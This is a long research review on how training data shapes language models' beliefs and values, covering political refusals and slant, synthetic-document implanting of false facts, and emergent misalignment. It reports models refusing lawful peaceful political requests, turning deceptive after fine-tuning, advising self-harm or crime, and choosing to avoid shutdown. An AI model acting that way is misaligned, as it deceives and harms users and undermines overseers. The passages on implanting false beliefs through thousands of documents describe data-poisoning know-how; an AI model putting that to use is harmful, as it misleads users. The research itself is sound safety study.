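DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, may be an example. In the replication by Waight's team, its Chinese answers about China were rated more favourable than its English ones in only about 59 per cent of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing models with each other in the same language, and it found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both languages. Slant that a model absorbs from Chinese web text should appear mainly in Chinese. A slant this strong in English suggests that the developer's own choices contributed, although an unusual mix of pretraining data could also explain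 it.

Refusals can also distort the picture a user gets. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from China and the United States with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. Whether a request would help people organise affected their refusals more than whether it criticised the government, and they refused some requests to organise peacefully in the government's support. Earlier research found the same priority in China's social media censorship, which tolerates much criticism but suppresses posts that could bring people together.

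The evidence for a broader difference between countries was much weaker. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when the researchers reassigned the country labels among the eight models in every possible way, about 24 per cent of the assignments produced a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

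Liu and colleagues also can't tell where the refusals come from. Developers usually use post-training to teach a model what to refuse, but pretraining data or a separate filter on the finished service could produce the same behaviour. The models could distinguish criticism from organising when asked to classify requests, yet they still refused some requests that involved only criticism, which suggests that ignorance isn't the cause.

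A model like that might have learned the true death toll but refuse to give it, in which case different post-training could fix the answer. Until then, a user who gets a plain refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. When asked in Chinese, the models more often deflected the request instead, and a user who gets a fluent reply about something else may not realise that anything is missing.

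## Whether a model can tell true from false in its own training data

Post-training can't correct a falsehood that nobody at the company has noticed, so the model would have to avoid learning it from the corpus. Training rewards a model for predicting its text, whether or not the text is true, but true statements might be easier to predict than false ones because many of them follow from the same few rules or events. If so, a model would tend to favor the truth even when its corpus contained as much error as fact.

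### Random mistakes and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea on mathematics, where the right answers are not in dispute. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and trained small models from scratch on corpora that contained each problem twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In one corpus the errors were random, so a step might turn 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The first corpus resembles news coverage in which careless newspapers each get a death toll wrong in their own way, and the second resembles coverage in which a ministry divides every toll by ten.

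Researchers usually test for a preference by checking whether a model gives more probability to the correct solution than to one wrong solution. That test is too easy to pass. If a model has no preference, it might give half its probability to the correct solution and spread the other half over ten possible errors. Each error then gets 5 per cent, and the correct solution beats every one of them. Krestnikov therefore added up all the errors that his generator could have produced:

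share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(false)].

Half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50 per cent, however many forms the errors could take. A score clearly above 50 per cent means the model favours the correct solution.

| Wrong solutions in the corpus | Model size (parameters) | Share for the correct solution |
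|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 86 million | 59.0% |
| One false rule per problem type | 3.5 to 86 million | 43.5 to 48.8% |
| Random errors | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5 to 56.8% |
| One false rule per problem type | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 49.3 to 50.7% |
| Errors in a pattern the model can learn | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 43.1 to 44.7% |

The models had a modest preference for the truth over random errors and none over a consistent false rule. The usual test would have given the 86-million-parameter models a score of 87.4 per cent with random errors, overstating their preference about fourfold. Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, although they also gave probability to solutions that never occurred in training, which could hide a small preference. The scores slightly below 50 per cent for the false rules don't mean that the models preferred falsehood, because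 the false solutions were a little shorter on average and shorter strings get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were 46.7 to 49.3 per cent.

For the last row of the table, Krestnikov kept the same set of possible errors but changed how they were assigned to problems. Each wrong product was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount. A clerk who understated each province's deaths by its own fixed percentage would leave a similar pattern in a register. At 474 million parameters, the correct share fell from about 55 per cent with random errors to about 43 per cent with the learnable pattern, where 50 per cent is neutral. When the amount depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn, the share was about 49 per cent.

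In a direct comparison with the one error that the pattern picked out, these models still gave the correct solution 65 per cent of the probability, so the result doesn't show that they preferred the lie. The correct solution's share fell below 50 per cent only because the models also gave some probability to the other possible errors. Krestnikov says they may have just been less confident in the correct answer, but his saved results aren't enough to tell whether they were.

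Repeating a consistent falsehood makes a model much more likely to favour it. The smallest models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 per cent of pairs when false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, and in 90 per cent when the ratio was four to one. Four to one is also the ratio of the twelve articles that gave the low death toll to the three that denied it. A careful Bayesian reader who noticed that the twelve were copies would side with the three, but these models favoured the majority. Random errors have much less effect, even when they outnumber correct solutions. When each problem came with four different random errors, the correct solution received 36 per cent of the probability at 86 million parameters, compared with the 20 per cent expected from frequency alone.

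Much of a model's protection against random error therefore has little to do with recognising truth. Random errors split their share of the probability among many wrong answers, which leaves the correct answer as the most probable. If a forger makes all the sources agree, that share goes to a single wrong answer instead. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8 per cent right, and those trained with a false rule got 35.5 per cent right.

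An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper explained the results by compression. One correct rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes, so a model would tend to learn whichever account is shorter to describe. Krestnikov no longer presents this explanation as established. When the number of false rules went from one to two, the models' score on the usual test rose from 47 to 79 per cent, which had seemed to support compression, but the share stayed at 48 per cent. Making a single false rule longer to describe didn't raise the share either. Compression may still contribute, but neither experiment measured it.

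The model did favour the correct solution over one consistent false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception, so a developer can't use his results to predict which consistent falsehoods a model will resist.

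This is one author's work on models far smaller than commercial ones, and at the billion-parameter sizes he trained only two models for most conditions. He found the same lack of resistance when he replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan", but he couldn't control for length as well in that experiment. The mathematical corpora also contained no outside evidence against a false rule. A model that learned a(b + c) = ab + c saw no textbook that gave the correct rule and no shopping bills whose totals conflicted with the false one. The coherence argument depends on this kind of evidence, which a commercial model's training data includes.

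### Learning whom to trust

A model might also discount a false account because of where it came from. In 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether models learn to do this. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements about who each alias referred to. A random string of letters at the start of each statement identified its source. One source was always right and the other was always wrong. If the reliable source said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data confirmed that xyz was a queen.

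The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, with nothing to show which were true. When answering questions, the model relied more on the new statements from the reliable source. The effect became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. So commercial models may well do something similar with real newspapers and websites.

But learned trust can also help a deceptive source. When the "reliable" source was right 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed that source's false statements, which other training data contradicted, more readily than the unreliable source's true ones. If a state news agency reported football results and the weather accurately for years, a model might learn to trust it and then accept its false death toll.

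The model may also retain a claim without retaining its source. In the main version of the experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered questions about an alias, but the classifier couldn't identify which source had defined the alias. It succeeded when the alias came before the source's tag in each statement, so the result depends on wording. Still, a model that has retained a claim without its source can't easily revise the claim when it learns that the source was a propaganda office.

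Results were less encouraging with more realistic documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false claims to a much larger model and varied how credible the documents looked. Whether the people and institutions in them were real and respected, invented, or missing made no clear difference to the model's belief. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief somewhat, though it also made the documents more generic. The belief was strengthened most by documents that agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly. In the epidemic case, the government would therefore gain more from keeping its story consistent than from publishing it in prestigious newspapers.

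Models weigh sources when several appear together in a prompt, but not very well. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models and found that they favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse the preference. Both tendencies could mislead a model reading about the epidemic, since the false toll comes from a ministry and a nurse's post is closer to the true one. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, found no model that consistently favoured the right source. Llama models favoured whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last.

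### Planting one false fact

Slocum and colleagues studied how deeply a model can believe something false. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false claim, they wrote a short description of a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence. A language model used this description to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained open model from Meta, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

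They did this separately for 24 false facts, in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Specific reports |
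| Subtle technical claims | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Expert knowledge |
| Egregious claims | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers used three tests of whether the model had done more than learn to repeat a claim. The first was whether it applied the claim to tasks that didn't mention it. For the false fact that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, they asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices in the proportions of the Fibonacci sequence. Asked whether a finance degree should include neuroscience, the model recommended it and cited made-up brain scans from the documents as evidence. Except for the egregious claims, models applied the implanted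 facts in most such tasks.

The second test measured how well the false beliefs withstood challenge. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly for most claims. They also had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the false claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The trained models mostly kept defending the claim, and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented documents.

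For the third test, the researchers trained a classifier, called a probe, to use the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. It classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Stricter probes, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, found most of them but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These probes may have been detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does. A developer would also need a set of claims already known to be true or false to build such a probe.

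Egregiously false claims took more documents to implant than plausible ones and were much easier to dislodge. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when shown a text stating the law and asked what was wrong. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted quite well how deeply the model would believe the claim after training.

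A false death toll is like the earlier events, which were easy to implant. "The epidemic killed 5,000 people" is an ordinary sentence, and only specific reports contradict it. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, which a national press could supply.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions against assuming that a model believes an implanted claim. The model might be playing a role, or might hold the claim in some contexts and drop it in others, as with the inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues checked for role-play by telling an untrained model to pretend that the claims were true. It kept up the pretence on simple questions but gave up the claims when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas the trained models mostly kept them. A user who asks only for the death toll is misled whether the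 model believes the false figure or is playing a role.

### More thinking and bigger models

Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning made almost no difference to whether a model rejected false facts it had been trained on. They tested six of the false facts on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They prompted it to think critically, question how reliable its knowledge was and look for contradictions. They also varied the length of its reasoning, in one version by asking it to reason as if it had a full working day. In one case, its reasoning discussed the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F.

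The model switched answers while reasoning in at most about a tenth of cases. It usually switched from false to true when the claim was egregious, but more often from true to false when the claim was more plausible. Reasoning moved the model towards the answer its other beliefs supported, and by then those beliefs included the planted falsehood.

Within several families of open models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted the planted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the largest model was among the most susceptible. Together with the larger slant that Waight's team found in the more capable model of each pair, this is fairly strong evidence that capability alone does not protect a model from bad data.

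The experiment is weaker evidence about what a capable model could do with better training. The longest useful reasoning was about 1,200 tokens, after which the model began to repeat itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their firm beliefs, and that future training might. The models also had only their own memory to draw on. Outside evidence might have exposed errors that more reasoning would not.

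### Documents labelled as false

If models judged documents as they learned from them, an explicit warning should stop them from believing a false claim. Slocum and colleagues put a sentence at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A second version also summarized the false story and identified exactly which parts were untrue. A third opened by calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

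None of these labels made much difference to what the models learned in training, except with egregious claims. Yet when the researchers showed the models the same documents and asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and identified the contents as false.

The way training works may explain this. After the warning, the model must still predict several hundred tokens that treat the claim as fact, and storing the claim helps it predict them all. The warning is only a sentence or two, which soon becomes easy to predict and then stops affecting the weight updates.

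One wording did keep models from believing claims marked as false. The researchers trained models on conversations that began with an instruction declaring a set of claims false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer believed the claims. The researchers suspect that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it answers as itself. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents only partly prevented belief, and web pages rarely include such an instruction.

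Simple denials also have mixed effects. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test with some statements that an alias "is" a certain person and others that it "is not". Models absorbed the positive statements better when asked who the alias stood for. When asked about something like the person's country, they showed no such advantage, as if the word "not" were missing.

This could matter for fact-checking. Newspapers abroad may report the official toll of 5,000 in order to doubt it, and a model trained on their articles might still learn 5,000 as the true toll. But the labelled documents were an extreme case, because everything after the warning supported the false claim. In a real debunking, the writer argues against the claim throughout and gives a better number if they have one, so the model has something true to learn.

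### The same claim in a prompt

A model is less likely to adopt a false claim from its prompt than from its training data. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, placed false facts in a special field of the prompt for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. By this strict standard, the original model believed the facts 9 per cent of the time. It went along with them more often, but usually said they came from the prompt.

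Sutradhar and Roger also converted the model's internal activity into the words it most resembled. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "incorrect" showed up more than usual. Its internal activity therefore reflected the conflict between the prompt and what the model had learned, including in cases where it would have answered as if the false fact were true.

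They then trained the model to treat such facts as true. Each training example was a document that assumed a false fact, preceded by that fact in the prompt field. On facts that had not appeared in training, belief rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 different facts and to 86 per cent after 10,000. The internal signs of falsity disappeared as well. In one response the trained model made up authorities for the claim and dismissed the true account as outdated.

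Belief acquired this way was shallower than belief from training on documents about the fact itself. The model gave in more often when a user said twice that authoritative sources disagreed. Slocum and colleagues saw the same contrast in their larger model. Claims from a prompt influenced many of its answers, but the model tended to abandon them when challenged.

Developers could use this difference by having a model assess each document before training on it. That would catch the labelled documents and the inverse cube law, but not a plausible death toll, because nothing the model had learned would conflict with it. Sutradhar and Roger's result also counts against relying on the habit of doubt, because training on documents about just 100 facts removed much of it, at least in a small model.

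### One lie in a sound corpus

The coherence argument is right that a false claim has to compete with true ones. False claims about gravity failed under challenge because the model had already learned otherwise from physics textbooks, engineering manuals and accounts of planetary orbits. The warning labels worked only for claims that other training text contradicted in this way. Nothing else in the corpus contradicted Krestnikov's false rules, and most of them did as well as the truth. The protection seems to come from related true statements, and very little from a general ability to detect falsehood.

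If that is correct, experiments with one planted fact may understate the harm from a corpus that is distorted throughout. This is an inference, since none of these experiments falsified a whole body of connected knowledge in a large model. Slocum and colleagues say that they studied isolated beliefs, not larger systems of them. In each of their tests, the falsehood was new and nearly everything else the model had learned was still in place. A government that had rewritten the hospital statistics, the pension tables and the history of earlier epidemics would have removed much of what might make a toll of 5,000 look implausible. Training could then instill the false toll about as easily as a claim about an event after the training data ended.

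Other features of the experiments could make the danger look larger than it is. The researchers concentrated millions of tokens about one claim at the end of training, where they have the most influence, and included none of the original sources that would contradict it. A censor's articles would be scattered through trillions of tokens. Slocum and colleagues also started from a single consistent account and had a language model check the documents against it. A censor would have to stay consistent across every subject he touched, although he too can now use a language model to check.

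## Whether learning falsehoods changes a model's values

If learning a false death toll also made a model more likely to deceive people, the harm would spread to subjects on which it had accurate information. Experiments since 2025 show that some false training data damages a model's values. The damage seems to depend a good deal on whether the model believes the falsehood.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies whose code contained security holes. The fine-tuned model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it advised people to give themselves electric shocks and argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent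 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48.

The team also ran a control that has shaped most later explanations. They kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. A model fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad misalignment. A teacher who supplies flawed code on request has different motives from a programmer who slips a flaw into a trusting client's software. The values of the model trained on the original examples seem to have changed because of what those examples implied about their author.

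This matches the earlier distinction between a clerk who honestly copies a false death toll and an official who invents it. However, the control may not work in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both datasets, the ordinary insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers and the teaching version produced 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, the opposite of the expected result. He did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first training update, before it could show up in the model's answers.

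### Wrong advice and a bad character

Insecure code is a special case, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried training on ordinary wrong answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For every question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones included plausible technical detail.

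GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the domains, but not after training on correct ones. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors also caused misalignment, slightly more than obvious ones did. That difference may be partly an artefact, because the graders excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

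The effect also depended on how much of the training set was wrong. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in a programming dataset it appeared only when insecure code made up three quarters of the examples. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing 1 per cent of misaligned examples into ordinary fine-tuning data lowered one Qwen model's honesty score by 25 per cent, while a Llama model needed about 30 per cent before it clearly became more deceptive.

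The choice of training examples matters too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small selections from 5,900 examples of bad advice. Depending on which 5 per cent they chose, the model gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent or as many as 60 per cent of the test questions. The most influential examples also differed between models. A developer therefore can't assume that a fixed percentage of wrong answers is safe, or that a dataset that was harmless to one model will be harmless to another.

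Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many components, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They identified ten components, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The feature became more active even when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a level at which the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

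Strengthening this feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make its factual answers less accurate. A different feature, associated with sarcasm and satire, could reduce their accuracy. The character that recommends illegal acts and the tendency to get facts wrong are therefore at least partly separate in the model, even though training on wrong answers can bring out both.

### Was the bad character there already?

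A model might learn a bad character from the wrong answers, or the wrong answers might bring out a character that it could already represent. Nadaf tested the second possibility on his Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. He repeated this in four domains and found that the differences overlapped heavily. He calls the shared part a persona subspace, a small set of directions in the model's internal activity.

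He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activity throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. When he added the subspace to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. This is good evidence that much of what produces emergent misalignment was already in the model before fine-tuning.

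It is less clear what the removal did. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have lost the ability to represent any reckless character. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a model that had already been post-trained, so he can't tell whether pretraining created it. He studied only one model.

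If he is right, harmful fine-tuning mostly changes which character the model adopts. That would help explain why the change is often easy to reverse. Wang's team took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Between 120 and 200 examples were enough to remove nearly all of the misalignment. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving about 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, though in a wider set of tests some bad behaviour remained above its original level. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports restoring honesty in an emergently misaligned model without retraining, by adjusting its internal activity along a single direction.

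### Training on harmless answers that the model disbelieves

Wrong medical advice is both false and harmful, so training a model on it can't show which of the two damages the model's values. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by training models on harmless false answers about school arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

Their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the wrong answers itself after being told to be wrong without admitting it. It then rewrote each answer three times, making it worse each time. The researchers deleted the instructions, leaving only questions and confident false answers. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five sets. In samples from a smaller model, a mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one of the worst had it floating in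 the Gulf of Mexico.

The team fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. About 4 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on the mildest arithmetic errors, and more than 60 per cent were after training on the worst. In all four domains, the less the original model believed the false answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned copy became. The correlation was above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on a second set, associated with the UK AI Security Institute (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). Models trained on correct answers to the same questions showed no such change, and general ability remained largely intact, so the training had not simply broken the models.

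The researchers measured belief in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice test that offered the true answer alongside one answer from each level of wrongness. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option, and rotated the order of the options so that position wouldn't matter. The second was a truthfulness probe like the one in the experiments on implanted facts.

After fine-tuning, the models gave false answers in their own words but still preferred the true ones in the multiple-choice test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. In their view, a model that keeps saying what it doesn't believe becomes less honest in general. The change in internal activity fits this idea, because the traits that grew most were dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism.

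### One false fact at a time

Developers change individual facts when they update a model, but no sensible developer would train one on thousands of absurd answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore chose 12 facts, from 20 candidates, that were firmly established in the original model. For each one, they trained a copy of the model to assert the opposite. One copy learned to say that Remain had won the 2016 Brexit referendum by 52 per cent to 48 and that Britain had never left the European Union.

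All the models learned to assert their false fact, so the researchers asked how much of the original belief was left. They used the truthfulness probe to calculate

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements.

A large positive number means that the model still represents the truth as more credible than the falsehood, and a number near zero or below means that it no longer does. The higher the number, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the second set. Squaring these correlations shows that the number accounts for about 92 per cent of the variation in misalignment between facts on the first set and 59 per cent on the second.

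The exception was a false claim about Pluto, which misaligned the model more than the model's surviving belief in the claim predicted. The researchers seem to have left it out of at least some of their correlations. One exception is worth taking seriously because they started with only a dozen facts.

The researchers then taught the same 12 falsehoods in a different way. In the first version, they had told the model that wrote the training answers to answer questions on each subject incorrectly and never acknowledge doing so. In the second, they described a world in which each claim was true, with the consequences that followed, and told the model that it knew this was the case. The instructions never appeared in the training data, so both versions consisted of ordinary questions and answers asserting the same falsehoods.

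The coherent story misaligned the model less for all 12 facts on Betley's questions and for 11 on the second set, where a claim about mitochondria produced equal misalignment either way. The benefit was large for some facts and almost none for others. The coherent story also left most of the models believing the falsehood. But belief doesn't explain the whole difference, because misalignment rose more slowly with surviving belief when the model had learned from the coherent story.

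Screening the training data would have given a developer little warning. A safety classifier flagged at most about 2 per cent of the false answers in any dataset as harmful, though it caught most examples of bad medical and financial advice. Internal measurements of traits such as dishonesty could distinguish false data from true, but couldn't show which of the two false versions would do more damage.

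### How firm is the link between disbelief and bad values?

The results in the two halves of *Knowingly Wrong* are not fully consistent. In the experiments on single facts, misalignment was higher when a probe still favoured the truth. In the experiments with thousands of wrong answers, misalignment increased as the training answers became more wrong, even though the probe became worse at distinguishing them from the truth. In those experiments, only the multiple-choice test showed that the models still preferred the true answers. The results support the idea that some kind of internal conflict matters, but a developer could not use them to decide which measure of belief to trust.

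The effect of disbelief is also hard to separate from the effect of wording. A model told to mislead people may write a little differently from one describing an imagined world, even when both make the same claim. A simple word-counting classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89 per cent of the time, although it did little better than chance on a fact it had not seen. An internal measure of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) was also higher for the answers meant to mislead on all seven facts tested. Some of the damage might therefore come from traces of deceit in the wording, whatever the model believes.

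Both explanations fit the earlier idea that a model takes on the character of whoever seems to have written its training text. The model's belief in the text would then affect its values by changing whether the writer seems honest. This would also explain why training on insecure code did little harm when a teacher had asked for the code. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test this account, but it requires fewer mechanisms than treating the two findings as unrelated.

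### What this means for the false death toll

Suppose one company trains a model from scratch on a corpus in which every source puts the epidemic's death toll at 5,000. The model believes this figure because it has seen no other. It is honest when it repeats the figure, and the experiments give no particular reason to expect its values to get worse.

A second company has a model that learned the true toll of 50,000 from a sound corpus. The government threatens to ban the product unless it gives the official figure, so the company fine-tunes the model to say 5,000. Users get the same wrong answer as from the first model. But the second model may still represent 50,000 as the truth, and the training may make it less honest on subjects unrelated to the epidemic. If so, the argument that data and values are inseparable holds for the second model, but the first could keep good values despite its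 false data.

This fits the earlier point that a perfect forgery should damage a model's values less than a clumsy one. It also makes the problem harder to notice, since the first model could fully pass tests for deception.

Corrections might also carry a risk. If the first company learns the true toll and fine-tunes its model to say 50,000, the model will learn to assert something it believes is false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update that contradicts a model's knowledge looks the same to the model as a lie. They trained only on falsehoods, so the risk from true corrections is an inference. Still, it would be sensible for the company to train the model on the evidence for the new figure, including the burial records and an account of how the censors worked, as well as on the figure itself. The researchers recommend checking whether a model believes an update as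 well as whether it can repeat it.

### From fine-tuning to a whole corpus

All of these experiments changed a finished model with a small amount of further training. We can only infer from their results what would happen to a model trained from the start on a distorted corpus, and some features of the experiments weaken that inference.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on questions and answers using only low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to a model's weights. They didn't try preference training or synthetic document fine-tuning, the method behind the experiments on implanted facts. Most of their work was on Qwen models, with some checks on Google's Gemma. They also discarded eight of their 20 candidate facts because the original model held no true belief for training to overturn. Those discarded facts are the closest to the case of a death toll that the censors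 hid from the beginning. The suggestion that a fully believed lie leaves values intact therefore comes from the low end of a trend, not a direct test.

Another difference is that the false statements in the fine-tuning experiments were the assistant's own replies, while those in a pretraining corpus would mostly come from newspapers and officials. A model can learn that a ministry lies without concluding that an assistant should lie. But if the state press dominated the corpus and its claims often conflicted with other text, the model would have many dishonest writers to learn from.

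The amount of damage probably depends on the model. Domingues and colleagues gave eight open models the same 13 kinds of harmful fine-tuning and measured eight forms of bad behaviour. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for a Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither size nor age fully explained the differences. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because the training method barely reached its unusual architecture. The team also trained each model only once on each dataset.

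Deception rose in every model, though by a negligible amount in Qwen3.8-27B, and it was the measure that changed most for nine of the 13 datasets. Training on faulty mathematics produced no misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, yet it raised the deception score by 0.31 on average. A developer who relied on those questions could conclude that the training had done no harm. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because the models were already fairly deceptive by this measure before the training and language models did the judging. Still, a modest rise in deception matters more to a user who wants a trustworthy death toll than whether the model would praise a dictator.

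If a few hundred good examples can undo emergent misalignment, the far larger post-training of a commercial model might well undo similar damage from its pretraining corpus. However, *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests without removing it. The misalignment came back when prompts resembled the original training data. A model that had picked up bad habits from text about an epidemic might therefore behave badly only when asked about epidemics.

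### Changing values during pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* tests more directly whether text in the corpus can shape a model's values from the start, although it covers text about AI rather than falsehood in general. The team pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion of higher-quality text. They varied only the material about AI systems. Some models also received synthetic documents, making up about 1 per cent of the training data, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly.

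The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would, for example, help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down. The first group of questions came from articles and described situations like those in the synthetic documents. The second group came from textbooks and described situations that the documents did not cover.

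| Change to the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect of the bad ones didn't extend to the textbook questions. Post-training reduced the differences but didn't remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unaltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25.

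After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the unaltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier for later training to target. But bad examples had a lasting effect in some versions of the experiment where they appeared only near the end of pretraining. The models trained on text about well-behaved AI were no better protected against emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned them on harmful data.

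The models were small and chose between two written options, so the results may not hold for commercial systems. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which now forms a large part of commercial post-training. But it shows that a corpus's effect on values can persist through a moderate amount of post-training.

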